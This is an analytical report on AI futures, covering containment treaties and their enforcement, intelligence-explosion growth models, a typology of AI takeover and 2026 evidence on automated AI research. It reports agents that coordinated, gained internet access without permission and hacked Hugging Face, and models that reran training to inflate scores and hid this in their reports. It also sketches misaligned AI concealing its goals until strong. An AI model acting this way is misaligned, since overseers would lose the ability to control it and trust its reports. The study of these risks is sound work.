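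Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project, perhaps with cyberattacks that spoil training or, in the extreme, with strikes on data centres. To keep the threat from starting a war, they recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, openness about data centres, and sites far from cities. They also want states to keep advanced chips and models from terrorists while using AI to strengthen their own economies and armies. This would contain only the most powerful AI, since AI too weak to alarm a rival could still spread widely.

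Barnett and Scher note that deterrence of this kind needs computer security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival states see each other's progress and interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only missile attacks would remain as a threat. It considers deterrence promising but finds a permanent stop to progress implausible.

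The Foresight Institute's two pathways to 2035 involve less coercion. One is "tool AI", which the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* describes as a future in which controllable systems speed up progress without replacing people. The other is d/acc, the decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration of technology. The announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, presents both as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

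Tool AI is containment if people could build more independent systems but choose not to. That choice was easier to imagine in August 2025, when the pathways appeared. Companies now use agents that complete tasks lasting more than a day, so a restriction to tools would mean giving up existing products. The d/acc pathway relies on making defences improve faster than attacks, so it isn't containment by itself. Barnett and Scher doubt that this can work for biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to defend against.

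In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes milder measures: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but these delays could add up. If each generation would otherwise take six months, a 90-day delay would stretch it to nine, leaving AI two generations behind after three years. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers could keep working with their older models.

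### When a country would break the deal

A simple example shows what an agreement between the US and China needs in order to last. **All the numbers are invented.** In each cell, the first number is the value of the outcome to the US and the second is its value to China.

| | China keeps the deal | China breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the deal** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **US breaks the deal** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

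Without enforcement, each country does better by breaking the deal. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the other country keeps the deal, and 2 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. Both therefore break it and get 2 each, although they could have had 6 each by keeping it.

Enforcement changes this. Let C be the value of cooperating, W the value of cheating successfully and L what a cheat has left after punishment. If q is the chance of being caught and punished, cheating on a partner who keeps the deal pays when

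(1 − q)W + qL > C

which is the same as q < (W − C)/(W − L). With C = 6, W = 10 and L = −4, cheating pays only if q is below 4/14, or about 29 per cent.

| Situation | C | W | L | Chance of punishment needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 10 | −4 | 29% |
| Superintelligence would be a much bigger prize | 6 | 30 | −4 | 71% |
| The deal brings few benefits | 3 | 10 | −4 | 50% |
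| Leaders fear losing control of what they build | 6 | 5 | −4 | None |

The third row suggests that a complete shutdown may need stricter enforcement than Plan A, because it offers its members mostly safety, while Plan A offers them growth and new medicines. In the last row, nobody cheats even without inspectors, because cheating is worth less than cooperating.

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres, which makes **verification** easier because they are hard to hide. The monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion to develop and start producing, and would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Inspectors could begin without this hardware by checking that the machines are switched off. But verification gets harder as the world builds more chips. If total computing power grew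 100-fold, a secret project using the equivalent of 1 per cent of today's total would account for only 0.01 per cent of the new total.

**A small number of chip suppliers** makes this task feasible. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. All are in the US, China or countries close to one of the two. Inspectors can therefore track new chips from the factory onward, which would be impossible if hundreds of firms made them.

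**Slow algorithmic progress** keeps the chips that inspectors miss from becoming dangerous. The team's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, or one part in 200. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, after about 7.6 years (2^7.6 ≈ 200) the project could do what all the world's chips could do at the start. If they halved it every six months, this would take less than four years. Alexander warns that such deals become impossible once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous system.

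**The temptation to cheat** depends on W and C, and so partly on what leaders believe. W looks large to leaders who think the first superintelligence will obey them and small to those who think it will obey nobody.

Davidson thinks Plan A is weakest on enforcement, since even perfect detection is useless if the other side won't act on it. Suppose the US cheats and China finds out. If China destroys the US data centres, the US destroys China's in return, and China ends up with, say, −2. If China joins the race instead, it gets 2. A government that considers nothing else will race, so q is zero and the deal was never enforceable. China will carry out the threat only if it also fears that the race could end in catastrophe. If a catastrophe is worth −100, China has to think the chance of one is above about 4 per cent. In nuclear deterrence the threat of retaliation discourages the first strike,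 but here it discourages the punishment.

The deal may therefore weaken if alignment research goes well, because governments would become less afraid and less willing to wreck their economies to punish cheating. Kokotajlo describes a case in which a new president trusts the research and races ahead while other countries hope for the best. He argues that this would still be safer than today's race, since by then people would have had years to study the problem. But that depends on the research having made AI safer, and he considers mistaken approval by regulators the most likely way for Plan A to fail.

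### A stage or an end state

Containment can lead to symbiosis if people use the time to make AI trustworthy and can then lift the limit. The length of the delay matters less than what happens during it. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, five years spent studying the right kind of AI, with help from capable models, could reduce risk much more than ten years at a low level of capability.

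Even a long pause could leave the world hardly any safer. The AI Futures Project has run about ten tabletop exercises in which the US and China start out wanting a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average than its usual exercises, but in roughly two of them the players wasted the time a deal had bought. In one of these, the players capped computing power without monitoring how companies used it, and made little progress on alignment. A new American government then lifted the cap, and misaligned AI took over.

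A limit becomes an end state if nobody can meet the condition for lifting it, or if the people who enforce it don't want it to end. Barnett and Scher's halt is meant to be temporary, but it would become permanent if researchers never found good enough evidence of safety. Plan A also lets its pause continue as long as alignment remains unsolved.

It is doubtful that a limit could last that long. One *AI 2040* author puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent. If that rate stayed constant, a deal would have a 25 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and about a 3 per cent chance of lasting 50. The rate could fall as inspectors gain experience, or if AI research became as taboo as human cloning. The evidence from arms control is mixed. The START treaties between the US and Russia limited nuclear weapons for decades before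 the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Plan A itself may not end in symbiosis. From 2040, AI holds what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse an order to launch them. People are rich and the AI is supposedly aligned, but they can no longer switch it off. If its capability then grows faster than people can correct it, the result would count as breakaway growth under this report's sorting procedure. To reach symbiosis by that test, people would have to lift the limit on what AI can do while keeping the power to restore that limit.

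## What makes a future one of breakaway growth

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from this passage, as much of the debate about breakaway growth does. But the debate often runs together three developments that have different causes:

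- **Runaway capability:** AI improves AI, and each improvement brings the next one sooner.
- **Runaway production:** machines build more machines with little human labour, so output grows as fast as they can copy themselves.
- **Loss of human control:** people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that matter most.

### Each without the others

A company's AI, running in a few data centres, might rewrite its own training software until it far exceeded human ability, while staff could still switch it off and the rest of the economy hardly changed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, expect such an explosion to have large effects. But they accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation all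 take time.

Production could have breakaway growth even if AI never improved. If robots and factories could double their own number every year using the same software throughout, there would be about 1,000 times as many after ten years (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and their owners could still cut the power. Plan A comes fairly close to this in 2032, when the American economy grows by about 50 per cent under an agreed limit on AI capability.

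People could also lose control without any explosion. Gradual disempowerment requires only useful AI and a long time, and in Lo and Zhao's two-population model, people can die out even though no AI becomes more capable. Chan and colleagues describe a small real case from July 2026. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to security tests, isolated from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

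A future belongs to the breakaway family only if capability or production runs away and people cannot stop it in time. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, both run away and people cannot stop them in time. In one scenario in *tales of takeover in ccf world*, the equivalent of millions of brilliant researchers enters every field and automated factories build what they invent, but the AIs mostly do what people want. If people could also still stop the AIs, that future would be outside the family, however fast it grew.

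### The growth equation

Let A be a measure of AI capability or of AI-run production. A simple equation covers growth that slows down, stays steady or speeds up:

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

Here c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cAᵉ. If e is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. As A rises, the rate falls if e is below 0 and rises if e is above 0. All three cases in the table start at A = 1 with an initial growth rate of 3 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

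| | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 years | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| After 60 years | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| After 66 years | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

When e is above 0, A reaches infinity on a definite date. The time needed for each small gain dA is dA divided by the speed of growth, so the total time is the sum of these from the starting value A₀ upwards:

t* = ∫ dA / (cA^(1+e)), from A₀ to infinity, = 1/(e × g)

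where g is the starting growth rate. With e = 0.5 and g = 3 per cent, t* is about 67 years. With g = 100 per cent, it is 2 years.

At e = 0.5, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.41, so the next doubling takes 71 per cent as long. Starting at 100 per cent a year, the first takes 7 months, the second 5 and the third 3.5. (The disputed curve in the *AI 2027* timeline model, on which each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, corresponds to an e of about 0.15.)

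#### Why the curve stops

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Chips, energy and raw materials run out, or the software approaches the best that is possible, and the curve flattens into an S. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives an example of how badly the equation can fail. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with e = 1 to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. By that date, the population was growing by only about 1 per cent a year, and the rate was falling.

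Ord adds a less obvious limit, the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. However large the improvements become, A can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more. In the two-year example, the fourth doubling takes only about two and a half months. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, the equation would stop working once A had grown eightfold. Developers might get round this by improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training cheaper.

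Growth can also accelerate forever without ever becoming infinite. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, which makes A grow faster than any exponential but keeps it finite on every date. The usual equation doesn't cover this kind of growth because it makes dA/dt proportional to a fixed power of A, and no fixed power produces it.

Whether the curve ends in an infinity hardly matters to people living through it. With e = 0.5 and g = 100 per cent, A doubles ten times in less than two years, growing about 1,000-fold. The equation could fail straight afterwards and still have described two years of great historical importance.

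### When research speeds itself up

The value of e depends on a race between research effort and the difficulty of finding new ideas. Ord and others start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above 0, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in A slows.

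If AI can do the research, the number of researchers depends on the software. Twice as efficient a program lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so L = CA, where C is computing power. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

which is the growth equation with e = λ − β. Research therefore speeds itself up only if λ is greater than β. Economists usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. In plain terms, doubling the total research effort has to more than double the efficiency of the software.

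Most inventions fail this test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the photocopier. It saved researchers trips to the library, including the researchers designing the next photocopier, but this feedback died out almost at once.

#### Estimates for AI

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues, who cite these estimates, calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, fully automated research would be ten times as fast as today's within about a year and a half.

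The estimates of r imply very different timelines. Suppose β is 0.5, an invented value, and software efficiency starts out growing by 100 per cent a year. If r is 1.2, e is 0.1 and efficiency reaches infinity in the equation after 10 years, while if r is 1.9, e is 0.45 and it takes 2.2 years. A government could still prepare after the growth had begun in the first case, but probably not in the second.

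*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the evidence on returns as inconclusive but strong enough to justify preparing. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that software feedback would make progress accelerate. These opinions are not fully independent, because Tom Davidson, the critic of Plan A, co-wrote both the paper by Chan and colleagues and the analysis behind the even odds.

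All of this concerns research that AI does entirely by itself. For research that people and machines do together, as they do now, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the strengths of the links around each feedback loop. On its rough calculation, the loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that self-improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues also think that AI has not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

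Part of this disagreement is about the tasks that only people can do. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the slower of two processes limits how fast research capacity can grow: the rise in effective computing power, or the takeover of the remaining human tasks by better AI. Enormous gains in efficiency could therefore achieve little if a few tasks still required people.

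Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, which makes the argument harder to follow. Some use it for any help that AI gives to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, which the company says it has not yet achieved. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explain in a 2026 note for METR that they avoided it as a technical term because its meaning varies. They see several ways an acceleration could fade, but don't think the evidence for any of them is strong enough to rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

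#### The compute bottleneck

The most serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million AI researchers who share the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

How much this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with the formula

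R = ((K^ρ + L^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ)

where R is useful research, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour and ρ shows how easily one replaces the other. Start with K and L both at 1, then raise L to a million and leave K unchanged. If ρ is 0.5, research grows about 250,000-fold. If ρ is −1, it only doubles, and no number of extra researchers would take it further. (Both values of ρ are invented.)

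Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour can replace it fairly easily in their basic model, but not in the one that accounts for the growing size of the best AI models.

The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what works in a huge model by testing small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that people already extrapolate from very small models, and that more research might improve the technique. Ten years of data from four companies is also little to base an estimate on, particularly as none of them had close to a million researchers. The objection is unresolved, but it applies mainly to software. If AI also helped produce more chips, K would grow too.

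### Intelligence, technology and industry

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three explosions, which could follow one another. In an intelligence explosion, AI research effort grows extremely fast, perhaps because AI improves its own software. In a technology explosion, this effort spreads to other fields and produces a century of progress in less than ten years. An industrial explosion follows when machines also take over physical work and production grows very fast.

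Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year AI of a given ability becomes about 10 times as efficient to run and the computing power available for it grows about 2.5-fold, so the "AI population" can grow 25-fold. On these estimates, once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at close to that rate.

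They describe this as at least 600 times faster than the growth of human effort, because 2,400 per cent is 600 times 4 per cent. Measured by doubling time, the ratio is about 80, since at these rates AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort about every 18 years. That is still an enormous difference, and the argument doesn't depend on the figure of 600.

The technology explosion doesn't depend on software feedback either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow about 12-fold a year for a decade without it, mostly through more and better-used chips, and about 40-fold with it. Very fast technological change could therefore still happen even if diminishing returns or scarce computing power prevent runaway capability. The step from research effort to results is weaker because, as they acknowledge, progress would be slower in fields that need expensive or slow experiments,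 such as drug development, than in mathematics.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the industrial stage by adding money to the feedback. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors leads to an infinity within six years. Because so little is automated outside software, this result depends heavily on the estimates of software returns. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a similar model, in which whether growth explodes depends only on labour's share of the economy, how quickly returns diminish in technology sectors, and the share of tasks that machines do.

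Faster growth also makes it harder for people to stay in control, even if no AI resists them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. It would be as if technology advanced at its historical speed while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

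Defences may also fall behind faster in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could speed up both attack and defence in computer security. In biology, AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each patient.

### Telling takeover scenarios apart

In an AI takeover, the extreme form of lost control, AI systems with goals that people would reject make the most important decisions about the future. Three variables are enough to distinguish the best-known scenarios.

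**Speed** refers to whether capability jumps far ahead of what past progress would suggest. By this definition, capability that doubles every few months counts as slow if it was already growing at that rate. **The number of powerful systems** distinguishes a takeover by one AI from a takeover by many. **The nature of the misalignment** refers to where the bad goals come from. In outer misalignment, developers reward the wrong thing, such as sales at any cost. In inner misalignment, they reward the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training.

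With two values each, the variables give eight combinations. These four show how much the stories differ:

| Speed | Systems | Misalignment | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | One | Outer | A laboratory's AI suddenly outgrows all others and pursues a badly chosen target at everyone's expense |
| Fast | One | Inner | An AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act on its own goal, and nobody has time to react |
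| Slow | Many | Outer | AI-run companies compete for profit until people no longer understand or direct the economy |
| Slow | Many | Inner | AI systems spread through government and industry, then turn on people together during a crisis |

The distinctions matter because a precaution against one kind of takeover may do nothing about another. Guarding the leading laboratory could prevent a sudden takeover by one system, but not a slow one by thousands of companies. Giving a system better targets would correct outer misalignment, but inner misalignment might remain, because the system already appears to do what its developers want.

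The speed variable overlaps with runaway capability, and the other two concern control. None of the three covers production, so the same combination could describe an AI that rules from a few data centres or one with a vast industry of robots. The variables also apply only to takeovers by AI, so the eight combinations leave out a person who uses an obedient superintelligence to seize power.

### The evidence of autumn 2026

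METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete, are relevant to runaway capability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they double about every 3.6 months. That is extremely fast, but a constant doubling time means that e is 0. At this pace, the 27-hour horizon of the best public models would grow about 1,000-fold in three years, to nearly 14 years of full-time work. If each doubling instead took 10 per cent less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in three years.

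The two paths would be hard to tell apart early on. Over the first year, the average doubling time would be about 3.1 months on the accelerating path and 3.6 on the steady one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions moved the doubling time by up to 10 per cent, slightly less than this gap. The time horizons were much less certain, and one plausible error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even a clear acceleration would not prove that AI was causing it, because companies are also spending more on chips and staff.

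The tasks are also weighted towards work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so it may be one of the remaining human tasks that slow down the rest.

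OpenAI's figures bear more directly on the feedback loop because they come from inside a company that builds AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that some researchers were using $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still regards people as central to AI development.

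A success rate near one half does not imply an explosion. If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. Today's real speedup is probably smaller than 1.9 times, because OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and people have to check the results. Because automating the last few tasks adds the most speed, years of modest gains could come before a very sudden one.

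METR has also examined Anthropic, where AI might be doubling the speed of progress, as Newsroom America reports. It is hard to know how much weight to give this claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A constant doubling of speed would also be a one-off gain, whereas runaway capability requires the speedup to keep increasing.

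AI may be automating AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development completed by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

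The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested whether models could carry out a whole research project. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a recent human method, unknown to both models, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

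Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, and they still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. They tested only a single task, and they note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the result is better evidence about the autumn of 2026 than about 2028. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that new bottlenecks may appear once the present ones are gone. For example, few people expected energy for data centres to be a constraint until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

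Epoch's test is also relevant to human control. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their own records show they knew this would inflate the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's report left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. People caught this because they checked every claim by hand. A laboratory with a million AI researchers could not check their work that way and would have to rely on other AI systems.

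None of these studies is evidence about runaway production. Every figure for software could double again without any new factories, and chip plants still take years to build. To watch for this kind of breakaway, governments would need to know how long robots and factories take to produce equipment worth as much as themselves, and how many people that requires.

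## Comparing scenario sets with each other and with events

Matching scenarios by name is unreliable because teams often give similar futures different names and sometimes give different futures the same name. In the British set's Take-Off scenario, the leading AI has hidden goals and controls critical systems. The Centre for Future Generations also has a Take-off scenario, but only one of its two endings is a loss of control.

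It is safer to compare scenarios after restating each one on the same few dimensions: how capable AI is on a given date, whether people can correct it, who gains from it, how many companies or states control it, and how governments treat each other. If a scenario doesn't specify one of these, it is better to leave a blank than to guess, because the blanks show which questions the set can't be used to answer.

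Before comparing whole sets, it also helps to check what period each one covers, which variables change, whether governments can respond to events, whether the authors give probabilities, and which of the three families appear. A difference in any of these can make two sets seem to disagree when they don't. For example, a set that ends in 2030 may leave out containment only because its authors expect a treaty in 2035.

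### The OECD set

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, ask only how capable AI could become by 2030. They wrote the paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, though it doesn't represent the OECD's official view. They used information up to October 2025, including interviews with nine specialists in AI and robotics. Their four scenarios differ in the rate of progress, and each has a historical parallel:

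- **Progress Stalls:** The best AI of 2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025, with better products built around it. Passenger aircraft levelled off in a similar way, at about 500 knots, after getting much faster between 1930 and 1960.
- **Progress Slows:** AI handles well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, but people still review important decisions. The parallel is antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s because researchers had already found the easy ones.
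- **Progress Continues:** AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person about a month, within limits that people set. The parallel is Moore's law, the doubling of chip power roughly every two years for five decades.
- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental work. The parallel is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster between 2000 and 2020 as new methods arrived.

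Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario on nine indicators of ability, where 5 is roughly human level. The scores for Progress Stalls are the same as the OECD's assessment of real AI in late 2024.

| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
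| Metacognition (checking one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Length of software task that AI completes half the time | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

The main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their present relative rates. Eight variants, two for each scenario, relax this assumption. In one variant of Progress Stalls, AI still gets better at narrow problems such as coding, and in the other it still gets better at simple tasks on a computer. Progress Slows has one variant with useful simple robots and another in which AI remains socially clumsy. Progress Continues has one variant in which AI can't retain what it learns and another in which it stays weak at physical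 work. The variants of Progress Accelerates go further than the main scenario. In one, AI also matches people at physical work, and in the other it becomes superintelligent.

Hobbs and colleagues calculate the task lengths in the last row by extending a trend, starting from a software task of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last in Progress Slows, the same time in Progress Continues, and 10 per cent less in Progress Accelerates. They call the 10 per cent "relatively arbitrary", but Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30 per cent less time than the last, and in 2034 if it took 3 per cent less.

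The scenarios have no assigned probabilities. The specialists interviewed for them mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

### Six sets side by side

| Set | Horizon | What varies | Can governments respond? | Probabilities | Families that clearly appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2026) | 2030 | Capability | Only as one possible cause of faster or slower progress | None | None |
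| UK (2026) | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | Six uncertainties | Yes, except the UK | None | Symbiosis and breakaway growth |
| Centre for Future Generations (2025) | Year by year, with a turning point in 2027 in one scenario | Nine yes-or-no parameters | Yes, including by a binding safety agreement | None, though the Centre calls a future without disruption improbable | Containment and breakaway growth |
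| Kilian and co-authors (2022) | From before 2042 to after 2062 | 14 dimensions | Yes, governance is one of the dimensions | Ratings of plausibility only | Breakaway growth |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | To about 2030 | A vote on slowing down and, in effect, how hard alignment is | Yes, through the vote | Separate forecasts of dates | Breakaway growth |
| *AI 2040* (2026) | 2029 to 2040 and beyond | The plan that the US follows | Yes, policy is the main subject | The authors' estimates for each plan | Containment, perhaps followed by breakaway growth |

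The OECD scenarios differ only in how capable AI is, which makes them the easiest to check against measurements but leaves out who is in control and who benefits. AI in the OECD's Progress Continues is about as capable as in two of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable, while in Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work. In Progress Accelerates, AI pursues broad goals and can revise them, but Hobbs and colleagues don't say whether anyone could stop it, so the scenario could be symbiosis or breakaway growth.

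Containment is just as hard to identify. Progress Stalls could happen because the technology reached its limits, investment collapsed or governments deliberately held AI back. Only the last would be containment, but all three would produce the same scores.

The British set has no clear case of containment, partly because it excludes UK policy. That exclusion doesn't fully explain the gap, since the United States and China could agree on a cap without Britain. Another reason is that the set's cooperation scale has no score for a joint limit on capability. Even at the top of the scale, countries agree on shared standards but continue to compete. An official could easily mistake this gap for a finding that containment is implausible.

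A short time horizon can leave out just as much. The deal in *AI 2040* begins in 2029, so a set that ended in 2030 would show at most a year of containment and not how the containment ended.

Breakaway growth clearly appears in four of the six sets and symbiosis in only one, although some of the Centre's more hopeful endings could arguably count as symbiosis too. These counts are weak evidence about which future is likelier, because authors choose scenarios partly for balance, as the British team did with Augmented Growth. The sets are also not independent. Hamish Hobbs led the OECD paper and advised both the British team and the Centre. The OECD team, the British team and the *AI 2027* forecasters all drew on METR's time horizons, so an error in that measure could mislead all three in the same direction.

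### How the British scenarios aged

The UK Government Office for Science used broadly the same method in 2023 and 2026 to build scenarios for 2030. Comparing the two sets offers a rare chance to see how scenarios age. An annex to the newer set lists the main changes.

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
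| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off, with Augmented Growth taking its place | New scenario |

The clearest rise was at the bottom of the capability scale. In 2023, the lowest outcome was AI that improved gradually and only responded to requests. By 2026, companies were selling agents that could plan and carry out long tasks, so that outcome was no longer possible. In the new lowest outcome, AI writes nearly all code and finishes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. The team also dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

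The scale shifted, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean weaker AI. AI Wild West's capability score fell from 3 to 1 when it became Open Frontier because the scenario now represents a slowdown instead of continued progress.

The new minimum is already becoming outdated too. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is more than three eight-hour working days. So within about five months of publication, public models could complete some software tasks as long as those in the minimum scenario, though only half the time. The minimum also includes abilities that METR's test doesn't measure, such as a basic capacity to learn on the job.

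The British document contained a hint that this might happen. It reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. Elsewhere, it gives a doubling time of roughly seven months. Scenarios updated using the slower figure would have been out of date almost immediately.

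The lowest OECD scenario, Progress Stalls, assumes less progress than any of the British scenarios. In it, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. The two sets were published only four months apart, but the OECD team used evidence only up to October 2025.

### When AI might complete a month's work

Progress Continues places month-long tasks in mid-2030, and METR's trend gives a way to check that date. From the 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, the time needed to reach a working month of about 167 hours is

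3.6 × log₂(167/27) ≈ 3.6 × 2.63 ≈ 9.5 months

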